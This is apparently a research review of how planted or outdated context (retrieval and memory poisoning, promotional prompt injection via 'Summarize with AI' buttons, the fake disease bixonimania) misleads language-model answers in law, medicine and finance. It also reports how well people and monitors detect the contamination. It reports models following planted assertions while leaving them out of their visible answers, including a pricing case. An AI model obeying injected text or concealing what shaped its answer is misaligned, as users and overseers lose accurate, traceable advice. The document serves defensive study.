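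Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured this effect in 13 open-weight models on 1,670 cases. Each model received the provisions that the court had relied on, either as they stood on the date of the decision or as they stand today. A panel of three other models graded the answers out of 10, using the marking scheme for the Thai bar exam. Today's text lowered the average score by 0.25 points where the legislature had amended a provision, and by 0.79 where it had repealed one. Scores changed by only 0.01 where the text was the same in both versions.

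These losses are much smaller than those in the EU experiment, partly because many amendments don't change the answer. The models lost 0.45 where the rule had changed and nothing where only the wording had. The best-performing model, Muse Glimmer 30B, lost 0.45 across all amended provisions and 1.35 on repealed ones, so having the right version mattered more for a model that used the documents better. The loss on repealed provisions comes from missing rather than misleading law, because the model usually had no current text to read. An automatic citation check would miss much of the problem with amended law, since the section number is often the same in both versions.

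Searching the web doesn't reliably fix this. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote German legal questions in which an earlier version of a statute applied. In one, a police officer ordered a blood test for a driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful then, but a change in August 2017 would have allowed it. On 113 such questions, GPT-5.2 reached a fully correct conclusion 49.6% of the time from memory, 46.9% with web search, and 72.6% with a collection of statutes filtered by date. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35.4% from memory, 63.7% with web search, and about 80% with the filtered collection. With web search, the models did better on questions about recent events than on older ones, which would be expected if the search mostly returned current statutes.

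In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), chatbots handled established Indian contract law well but did poorly on changes made by a 2018 statute. The results do not show whether old material in the training data or in the search results was responsible.

### Claims that the cited case does not support

American lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in brackets explaining what the case decided. If an assistant reads the brief but not the case, a misleading note becomes part of its evidence. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models could catch misleading notes when given the full opinion.

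The researchers showed a language model example notes from real briefs to demonstrate the usual style. The model then wrote 849 accurate notes on 85 recent decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. It also produced false versions of these notes, some contradicting the opinion and others adding something the opinion didn't contain, bringing the total to 3,396 claims. Seven models had to label each claim as supported, contradicted or not found.

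| What the false claim did | Correctly labelled, average of seven models |
|---|---|
| Changed a condition the court had set | 97% |
| Reversed the legal outcome | 96% |
| Swapped in another name or statute from the opinion | 91% |
| Credited the majority's view to a dissent, or the reverse | 86% |
| Added a procedural detail | 81% |
| Described an argument the court had not discussed | 80% |
| Added a precedent the opinion never cited | 72% |

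The models were good at spotting claims that the opinion contradicted but weaker at spotting claims that had no basis in it. They accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported and 15.4% of the baseless ones. Llama 3.3 70B raised the 15.4% figure considerably by accepting 48.8% of the baseless claims, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7%. Gemini may have had an advantage because Demir and Canbaz had also used it to extract the example notes from the briefs.

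There were only eight claims that all seven models got wrong, and the correct labels for some of the hardest claims are debatable. One claim described a case as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The test marked this as not found because the opinion gave only the section number of the traffic law. Most lawyers would probably accept the claim, since the section covers that offence. A strict test of the text has a purpose, but it counts some harmless background knowledge as error.

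A related failure occurs when every available source is real but the right one is missing, as when a search misses the leading case and returns similar ones. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, recreated this with 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case. The models had to choose what the cited case had decided from a list that included "none of these". In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right option with a similar ruling from another case. Six text-generating models picked a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of these passages. They included newer models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, though all were fairly small and ran with little or no reasoning. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, made this mistake least often, at 30%, but it also rejected the right ruling in 26% of the passages where one was available.

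### Planted passages and invented cases

Few experiments have directly tested planted passages in legal collections. The legal test in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation Within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* is far smaller than the medical one, with only ten combinations of settings, all based on Australian legal questions. The planted document reached the top two search results 78% to 92% of the time. The test did not measure whether any answer changed, and only two of the five kinds of planted content were about law. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) studies the problem in building regulations and cites a replication in which attacks became less successful as a collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand.

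False citations have also entered court opinions. In July 2025, Julien Xavier Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations and a reference to a case that apparently never existed, according to *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026). National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* describes a Quebec Superior Court decision whose reasons appear to cite fictitious cases. Nobody has established whether AI was involved in that decision.

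Demir cites a public tracker, kept by the lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin, that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, somebody cited a real authority for a point it didn't support, which is harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist. The tracker records errors that courts caught, so it doesn't show how many went unnoticed. The problem isn't entirely new, since an AI tool described in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found citation errors in briefs written before language models were available.

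An invented case can enter a legal database through a ruling that sanctions a lawyer for citing it, because the judge may name the case and research services then store the ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how those services represent such cases. If an assistant's software splits the ruling into chunks, one chunk could contain the false citation and another the judge's warning. A fake case could plausibly return this way, but the evidence so far shows only that false citations enter the record, not how often an assistant retrieves one and relies on it.

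### What a better legal experiment would measure

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each claim by whether its authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks and found none that graded whether models used the right version of the law. Grading only the conclusion also overstates performance. On German questions about recent amendments, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion from memory 40% of the time, but its reasoning was fully correct in none of those answers.

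A better experiment would use a realistic collection of dated and ranked sources. It would compare a clean run with runs that add an outdated statute, a misdescribed case, a forged passage or harmless text of similar length. It would record whether the search found the added text, whether the answer changed, and whether the answer disclosed the source. Practising lawyers would grade written advice, since multiple-choice options reveal too much about the answer. When Molfetta and colleagues removed the question from law exam items, Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the right option about 65% of the time.

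Slant should be tested separately, because a persuasive brief ought to have some effect. Suppose a model estimates a client's chance of winning at 50% from the agreed facts, 70% with only the client's brief, 35% with only the opponent's, and 52% with both. Honest advocacy would be expected to produce shifts like these. If the opponent's brief then misstates one precedent and the estimate with both briefs drops to 40%, the misstatement has lowered the estimate by 12 points. Repeating the test with the full text of that precedent in the collection would show whether the model checks the brief against the case or accepts the opponent's account.

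## Experiments on what users and reviewers can detect

A contaminated answer does harm only if the person reading it fails to notice. An assistant may have read five passages before it replied, but the user typically sees only the finished answer and perhaps some citations. Few people open all the citations, because they use the tool to avoid that reading. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found that people finished tasks faster, and with fewer queries, when a language model did the searching. With fewer queries, they also had fewer chances to find a source that contradicted the answer.

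The wording of the answer gives no warning either, since a model states a false threshold as smoothly as a true one. Readers also can't see how a model has changed the emphasis of its source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models changed the sentiment of the original text in 26% of cases. In the same project, 70 people read either strongly worded product reviews, in which nothing had been planted, or AI summaries of them. Readers of the originals said they would buy the product 52% of the time, and readers of the summaries 84%, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

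A user could ask the model for its reasons, but those reasons may leave out the real influence. In the pricing experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the intern's $160 figure and left that influence out of its reasons.

### People and agents using a manipulated assistant

Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested detection directly in *The Illusion of Choice*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They set up artificial decisions with known right answers. People made some with help from a RAG system, and AI agents made others on a person's behalf. In the manipulated version, the system drew on poisoned sources and had a system prompt instructing it to reframe the evidence it retrieved.

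| Measure | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in accuracy under manipulation | 50 points | 28 points |
| Corrected the first decision after new evidence | 40% | 93% |
| Suspected manipulation where there was none | 30% | 48% |

Even after the researchers revealed the manipulation, only 60% of the people in the manipulated condition recognised it, and 30% of those who used an honest system wrongly suspected manipulation.

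The agents' readiness to correct themselves helps only if the new evidence is sound. An agent that changes its mind 93% of the time could also be easy to mislead with a second planted passage, just as the trading agents were misled by a first. The falls in accuracy are the largest the team observed, and they come from two manipulations at once. Someone who plants a document in a hospital's collection normally can't also rewrite the system prompt, so planted documents alone might reduce accuracy less.

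### What a model mentions and what it leaves out

Linzmayer and Elhadad, at Columbia University, studied how false sentences corrupt answers and whether the corrupted answers can be caught. On 8,627 questions from MedMisBench, they compared two kinds of misleading sentence, each placed after the answer options. One was the benchmark's own fabricated clinical claim in favour of a wrong option, and the other asserted that the same option was correct without adding any medical content. The assertion cited a guideline or the patient whenever the fabricated claim did.

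The table shows uptake of the wrong option as a percentage. R1-14B is a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and GPT-5.4 ran with medium reasoning.

| Model | No added sentence | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0 | 62.8 | 73.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1 | 42.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 48.6 |

The bare assertion moved every model 10 to 27 points more than the fabricated evidence did, and the gap was widest in the strongest model. GPT-5.4 apparently had enough medical knowledge to reject many of the fabricated claims, but an assertion contained nothing it could check. The model's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 65.3% with fabricated evidence and to 44.0% with the assertion. An assertion attributed to an authority such as a guideline raised GPT-5.4's uptake by 71 points, one with no source by 53, and one attributed to the patient by 4.

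Random variation explains little of this. When R1-14B answered 444 questions repeatedly with no added sentence, 20.5% of its initially correct answers changed, but only 5.2% changed to the option the false sentences favoured. With the assertion added, 86.0% of the same answers changed to that option. But the exam format may exaggerate the effect, because a sentence that gives a letter as the correct answer looks like a leaked answer key, which patient records don't contain. The closest equivalent in a hospital would be an earlier note that states a diagnosis without the findings behind it.

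The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. Fabricated evidence overturned 19.3% of GPT-5.4's correct answers here, compared with 36.1% in tests by Zhou and colleagues, who used a different prompt and a wider range of questions.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then checked whether the models disclosed the added sentence on 1,153 of the questions, all with misleading sentences that named no source. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reasoning trace and each visible answer mentioned the sentence. A person who labelled 100 examples without seeing GPT-4.1's judgments agreed with it on 97. The reasoning traces of the two open models mentioned the sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, while the visible answers of all three models mentioned it in 7% to 90%.

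| Model | Answers mentioning the fabricated evidence | Answers mentioning the bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 13% |

The models' answers were therefore least likely to mention the sentence that influenced them most. Even the 90% is less reassuring than it looks, because an answer counted as mentioning the fabricated evidence if it repeated the claim at all, even if it presented the claim as the model's own medical knowledge. A doctor reading such an answer would see the false statement but have no sign that it came from a document.

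Among answers that did not mention the inserted sentence, GPT-5.4 had followed fabricated evidence only 2% of the time but a bare assertion 61% of the time. Since 87% of its answers in the bare-assertion test did not mention the assertion, more than half of all its answers in that test adopted the asserted option without telling the reader about the assertion.

To find out how a false sentence can influence an answer without appearing in the trace, the researchers took 40 silent traces from R1-14B that had ended on the wrong option. They cut each trace at intervals of four sentences and pasted the part before each cut after the same question, with the false sentence removed. The model then finished the trace 30 times for each cut. If it still reached the wrong option, the influence must have been in the reasoning it had already written.

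With fabricated evidence, the probability of the wrong option reached 50% about a third of the way through the typical trace. With the bare assertion, this happened about 70% of the way through. A person reading a bare-assertion trace might therefore find mostly ordinary reasoning followed by a conclusion it doesn't support. But models often commit to an answer near the end, and the experiment had no clean traces for comparison, so the late shift could also be normal.

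### What an automated monitor can catch

Since a busy clinician won't read thousands of traces, Linzmayer and Elhadad used another model, GPT-4.1 mini, as a monitor. It read the original question and either the trace or the visible answer, but it wasn't shown the false sentence or told which option was correct. It scored from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the decision. The researchers set the flagging threshold so that 5% of clean answers would trigger a false alarm.

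In one version, the monitor had only general instructions. In the other, it also had guidance on warning signs, such as a conclusion that goes further than the reasoning supports or an appeal to a guideline that the case doesn't contain. The figures are the share of corrupted decisions the monitor caught.

| Text the monitor read | General instructions, 5% false alarms | With guidance, 5% false alarms | With guidance, 1% false alarms |
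|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trace | 46% | 78% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b, answer | 9% | 23% | 4% |
| R1-14B, trace | 18% | 41% | 29% |
| R1-14B, answer | 18% | 32% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4, answer | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The best result was 78% from a trace and 32% from a visible answer. There is no trace result for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI withholds the trace, so a hospital that builds on that model has only the visible answer, which gave the weakest guided result at the 5% setting. Linzmayer and Elhadad conclude that when a provider withholds the trace, it makes a safety decision for every clinical system built on its model.

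The monitor barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones when neither resulted from contamination, so it was not just spotting wrong answers. It was consistently worse at catching corrupted decisions when the text never mentioned the false sentence, and the guidance did not eliminate that difference.

The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the guidance after studying the same answers they tested it on. The monitor also had a clean copy of the question, which let it notice claims that were not in the case. A hospital monitor would have to find a clean copy, and there might not be one if the false statement were already in the patient's record. The false alarm rate comes from runs without an added misleading sentence. It could well be higher when the input contains such a sentence and the model correctly rejects it.

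### What a flag is worth when contamination is rare

Half of the answers in a test may be corrupted, but in ordinary work the share should be far smaller, and this changes the meaning of a flag. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 10,000 answers and 1% of them are corrupted. That makes 100 corrupted answers and 9,900 clean ones. A monitor that catches 78% of corrupted answers at 5% false alarms will flag 78 of the 100, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900. Only 78 of the 573 flags are right, or about 14%. In general,

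share of flags that are right = (r × c) / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of answers that are corrupted, c is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the false alarm rate.

| What the monitor reads | Corrupted answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b trace, 5% false alarms | 78 | 495 | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b trace, 1% false alarms | 65 | 99 | 40% |
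| R1-14B answer, 5% false alarms | 32 | 495 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 answer, 5% false alarms | 19 | 495 | 4% |

If a clinician spent five minutes on each flag, reviewing the top row would take about 48 hours and the second row about 14. The stricter threshold misses 13 more corrupted answers but raises 396 fewer false alarms, and most hospitals would probably prefer it. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in six flags out of seven may also stop looking carefully.

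The monitor in the top row still has some value. Of the 9,427 answers it did not flag, 22 are corrupted, or about 0.2%, compared with 1% of all answers. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common contamination is. It would be 63% if 10% of answers were corrupted, and less than 2% if 0.1% were.

Nobody has a good estimate of the share of answers that are contaminated, and it would vary by subject because an attacker can target a single drug. Among 40 answers about that drug, reviewers would flag about two by mistake if none were contaminated and about 31 if all were. A hospital that counted flags by topic could therefore spot a planted passage that it would miss by judging each flag separately.

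### Physicians given wrong advice

Someone still has to decide whether a flagged answer is wrong. Several experiments have tested how well physicians do this. In most of them, researchers put errors directly into the advice instead of the model's context, but either way the physician sees a plausible recommendation that is false.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

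| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These figures average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If those three account for the whole loss, physicians' reasoning scores fell by about 28 points on the flawed cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss came from people who chose to use it.

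The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the flawed advice was worse than no advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a university's announcement of a talk on this research, mistakenly describes the loss as relative to unassisted physicians. It also cites another trial in which a course on using AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. Training evidently helps physicians get more out of a good model, but it did not stop them from following a bad recommendation.

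*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation that did include an unassisted baseline, with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy below what the professionals achieved alone. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is a concern for answers built on long records.

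The largest effect comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
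|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The product was fictional and its advice was a single category, so the numbers may not carry over to a chatbot that explains its answers. But the opening run of correct suggestions is realistic. An assistant with one planted passage in its collection would answer nearly every question correctly, so users would have good reason to trust it before they reached a contaminated answer.

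Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial studied only the chatbot's ordinary output, and a physician who ignores routine advice can still follow an alarming false claim.

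Most of the experiments also use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A physician with a real patient could ask another question or repeat a test, but might also be more tired and have less time than trial participants.

### Lawyers, judges and investors

Legal trials have mostly measured the benefits of AI. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level law students completed six tasks using a RAG-based legal tool, a reasoning model or no AI, and both AI tools significantly improved the quality of their work. These gains don't show whether the students would have noticed a false passage.

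In the largest legal experiment, which took place in real courts, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomised 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to different combinations of training and access to JudgeGPT, a RAG assistant that draws on the country's statutes and rulings. With access and tool-specific training, courts at the median level of exposure resolved about 6% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. However, appeals are a weak test for contamination, because if the assistant retrieved a repealed section and neither side's lawyer noticed, nobody would appeal on that ground. The tool-specific training also led judges to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take the most work to verify, and to use the tool more for tasks such as improving text.

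Encountering a bad answer may make lawyers more careful. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. However, people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and careful students are more likely to discover fabricated citations.

The clearest experiment in finance tested ordinary people rather than professionals. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two invented index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers told participants that it belonged to a bank with an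 interest in the choice. Paid human advisers also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

Few people notice this kind of pressure. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a study of 233 people, found that 13% of those who discussed a financial choice with a manipulative assistant reported signs of influence, as did 29% of those whose assistant also had a set of persuasion strategies to draw on. In both studies, the assistant had a motive to influence the user. A contaminated assistant may simply repeat a false document, without applying any pressure for the user to notice.

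Professionals can also trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes two experiments on auditors who resist AI-supported advice when it threatens their sense of their skills. An auditor who distrusts every AI answer would avoid being misled by contaminated ones but lose the benefit of the good ones. Reviewers need to tell good advice from bad, and general scepticism doesn't give them that ability.

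### Explanations, warnings and other aids

Showing reviewers more of the model's work can make them less accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of assisting people who checked AI output. When the model was wrong, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict together roughly halved a reviewer's odds of judging correctly. A reviewer who would have been right 70% of the time alone would be right about 52% of the time with this help. Aids that left out the model's verdict caused no statistically significant loss, although the estimates were still slightly negative. Reviewers apparently do better when they look at the evidence before seeing the model's interpretation of it.

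Danry (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

People may judge evidence better when they read the documents themselves instead of a model's answer. In *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), four people judged 64 political claims with and without retrieved documents, some of them misleading. The two with little political knowledge did better with the documents, and the two experts did well either way, while the same documents easily misled language models. Four people are far too few to settle the matter, and a lawyer with 3,000 documents can't read them all. Still, the test suggests that people are less able to resist bad evidence when a model processes it for them.

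Richer displays don't seem to improve judgement either. In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The more elaborate interfaces changed how often people followed correct advice but did not detectably help them reject wrong advice.

A warning about the specific case has done better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the judgements of three models from different families. Physicians with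 these aids scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic-light rating caused the improvement.

The traffic light also had an advantage that it would not have with contaminated context. The errors were in the recommendation, so the three models could check it against an accurate case description. If the false claim were in the patient's record, all three might accept it, and the light would be green.

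General warnings have narrower effects. Scientific American describes a Boston University study in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources badly and struggles with complex maths. The students then checked its summaries significantly more often, but not its maths, partly because some of them already trusted it with numbers. They also worked under a time limit, as most professionals do.

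The strongest result comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an experiment with 488 people who sought advice from an assistant with a hidden objective. An interface that pointed out the assistant's aims and tactics during the conversation cut the shift in users' beliefs towards that objective by 78%. This is much better than the result for the bank's chatbot, perhaps because a running commentary is harder to ignore than a general statement of interest. Some users recognised the manipulation and carried on anyway. But the interface could point out the hidden objective only because the researchers had written it. When a hospital or a bank has a planted passage in its files, nobody there knows that it exists or what it is for.

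## Contamination observed in deployed systems

Researchers know which text is tainted in a laboratory test because they added it, but in a deployed system somebody has to discover it, usually through a trace such as an odd link in an email or a citation of a disease that doesn't exist. Most of the field evidence therefore comes from cases where somebody happened to look.

### Advertising in an assistant's memory

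Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies had added instructions to this request for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it ahead of others. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found more than 50 distinct promotional prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. One promoted a financial blog as the place to go for cryptocurrency advice, and another promoted a health service as an expert source. The most aggressive prompts contained complete sales copy. Free tools generate buttons with these links, so a marketing department can add one by installing a website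 plugin.

Saved memory lets a single click affect answers to unrelated questions weeks later. When the reader clicks, the assistant runs the request as though the reader had typed it, returns a summary, and may save a note. In later conversations, the product puts saved notes into the context before the model answers. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes memory as trusted context, so a tainted note affects every request that recalls it for as long as the note exists. A planted passage affects an answer only if it appears in the search results for that question.

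In Microsoft's hypothetical example of this, a chief financial officer clicks a button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company from the blog, and the officer signs a contract worth millions. This could happen even if no document about the company appeared in the search results, and the citations under the answer would not show the note.

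A user who checks the assistant's memory settings may also find an advertiser's request recorded as their own preference. Microsoft tested the technique with a made-up productivity website. According to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, the stored entry recorded that the assistant had summarised an article from the site and treated the site as the user's preferred source.

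### What Microsoft's count includes

The figure of 50 counts different wordings. It doesn't show how many people received or clicked the links, how many assistants saved a note, or how many later answers changed. Microsoft published search queries that a company's security team can use to find employees who clicked such links, but it gave no click totals.

The count probably misses many buttons, because it covers links sent by email but not those that stayed on a web page. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, a post by the website-security company Reflectiz, reports similar buttons on marketing pages and on pages comparing a company with its competitors. Reflectiz sells protection against such threats, so its post is better evidence that the buttons exist than of how dangerous they are.

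Microsoft says that every case involved a real business and none involved hackers or scammers. This is partly because it counted only attempts to influence memory for promotional purposes. A criminal trying to steer patients towards a fake clinic might use the same method without appearing in the total.

Attempts can also fail or backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) tested a web page containing explicit instructions to recommend a brand, placed among 40 documents about wireless earbuds. Models with safety training could recommend the brand less as a result. That experiment used retrieved pages rather than saved memory, but it is a good reason not to assume that all 50 attempts succeeded.

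Microsoft's researchers saw contamination attempts aimed at Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Microsoft reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft says it protects Copilot with filters that block known patterns, separation of users' instructions from outside content, continuous monitoring, and settings where users can read and delete saved notes.

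Separating instructions from outside content may not help much here, because the button places its text in the user's own message. Asking users to confirm the prompt before it runs would address that problem more directly. *Share to AI*, the page for a WordPress plugin that adds such buttons, tells site owners that Claude may show a security warning when a link contains a ready-made prompt, but Reflectiz describes prompts running in Claude and three other assistants without confirmation. Neither account is dated, so they may describe different versions of Claude.

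The Decoder also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged developers probably can't eliminate prompt injection completely. It mentions Perplexity's BrowseSafe, a system that protects AI agents working in a browser from manipulated web pages. BrowseSafe addresses a related but different problem, since the pages in Microsoft's study could look normal to the assistant while the manipulation came from the button.

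### Instructions to AI on ordinary web pages

Web pages also contain text addressed to AI systems, for reasons beyond advertising. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected real examples and grouped them by purpose. An Excel tutorial page asked for a positive review. Another page tried to expose automated job applications by asking any AI to include a telltale phrase, and others protested against companies that copy web text for AI. One asked for a summary in ASCII art.

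A simple count of such pages would therefore mix marketing with bot traps and jokes, and would include text that most assistants ignore. For a bank, one fake positive review that changes a supplier recommendation matters more than a hundred requests for silly pictures, but a web scan can't show which of them had an effect.

### Bixonimania, a disease that doesn't exist

The record is more complete for an invented eye disease, because it includes answers from real chatbots. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students where language models get their information. In March 2024 her team posted on the blogging site Medium about "bixonimania", a supposed darkening of the eyelids from blue light. Two preprints, papers posted before peer review, followed in late April and early May.

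The team left human readers plenty of clues. As Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", and one paper says that its contents are made up. The papers also thank a colleague on the Starship Enterprise. A doctor might also have wondered about the disease's name, since "mania" is a psychiatric term.

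A search system could easily miss these signs that the paper is fake. The abstract in the 2024 version of *Bixonimania* describes an ordinary-looking randomised trial with 50 participants, half of them exposed to blue light for twelve hours a day. The jokes are in the title, methods and acknowledgements, so an assistant that receives only the abstract, or a chunk of it, would get the false claim without the admission that it is made up. The abstract's one scientific clue is that it gives the wavelength of the blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red.

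Chatbots soon described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026), a doctor's newspaper column, dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024 and says that on 27 April Perplexity gave a prevalence of one person in 90,000. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes Copilot calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini attributing it to excessive blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids.

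The second kind is more worrying for patients, because the disease's name came from the chatbot. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described her symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A patient with sore eyes might never have seen the name, though one already worried about blue light was more likely to.

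### Did search or training carry the disease?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment with training data in mind. She knew that developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and expected anything in it to reach the models eventually. She also mentions that current models take in live information from the internet.

The earliest answers probably came from web search rather than training data, given their dates. Copilot described bixonimania about four weeks after the first blog post and about two weeks before the first preprint. Developers normally need months to collect data, train a model and release it, so a model in use that April is unlikely to have learned the word in training. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, and Perplexity is also built around web search.

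A third possibility is that the model treated an unfamiliar word as the name of a real disease. Copilot's remark that the condition is intriguing and rare contains nothing from the posts, and a model might say the same about any disease-like name. Gemini's answer is better evidence of contamination because it includes the invented cause, blue light, although the question may have mentioned it. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 might come from a post or be a hallucination.

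| Question | If search supplied the claim | If training supplied the claim |
|---|---|---|
| How soon can it appear? | Within days or weeks of posting | When a model trained on newer data comes out |
| What happens when the page goes offline? | The claim fades as search indexes update | The claim remains in the model |
| Who else gets it? | Users of products that search the same sources | Users of every product built on that model |
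| Can a user trace it? | Possibly, through a citation | Hardly ever |
| Who can correct it? | The website, the search company or the organisation choosing the sources | The model's developer |

Restricting a hospital's assistant to a curated medical collection would have kept bixonimania out if the assistant had found it through search. An assistant that had learned of the disease in training could still mention it even though no document in the collection did.

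A direct test would ask several models about the disease with web search switched off, some with training data that ended before March 2024 and others with later data. It would also need a second invented disease that nobody had ever posted about, to measure how often models treat a made-up disease as real. The accounts in Scientific American and Smithsonian magazine don't describe such a comparison. By 2025, when ChatGPT could still suggest bixonimania from symptoms, the name could have come from either training data or web search.

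*Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, and several chatbots then began to give corrected answers. This doesn't settle the question either, because the corrections could have come from searches finding new articles that called the disease a hoax, or from developers fixing their products by hand.

### How the invented disease entered a medical journal

The false claim also reached a peer-reviewed article about real patients. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 people in India with dark skin around the eyes. One sentence in the discussion presents bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cites one of the fake papers. None of the patients had that diagnosis.

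The sentence directly follows the article's argument that long screen time makes the condition worse. The researchers had found a statistical link between screen time and severity in their own patients, so the invented disease seemed to confirm a finding from real data. This made it harder to notice than a claim that stood alone.

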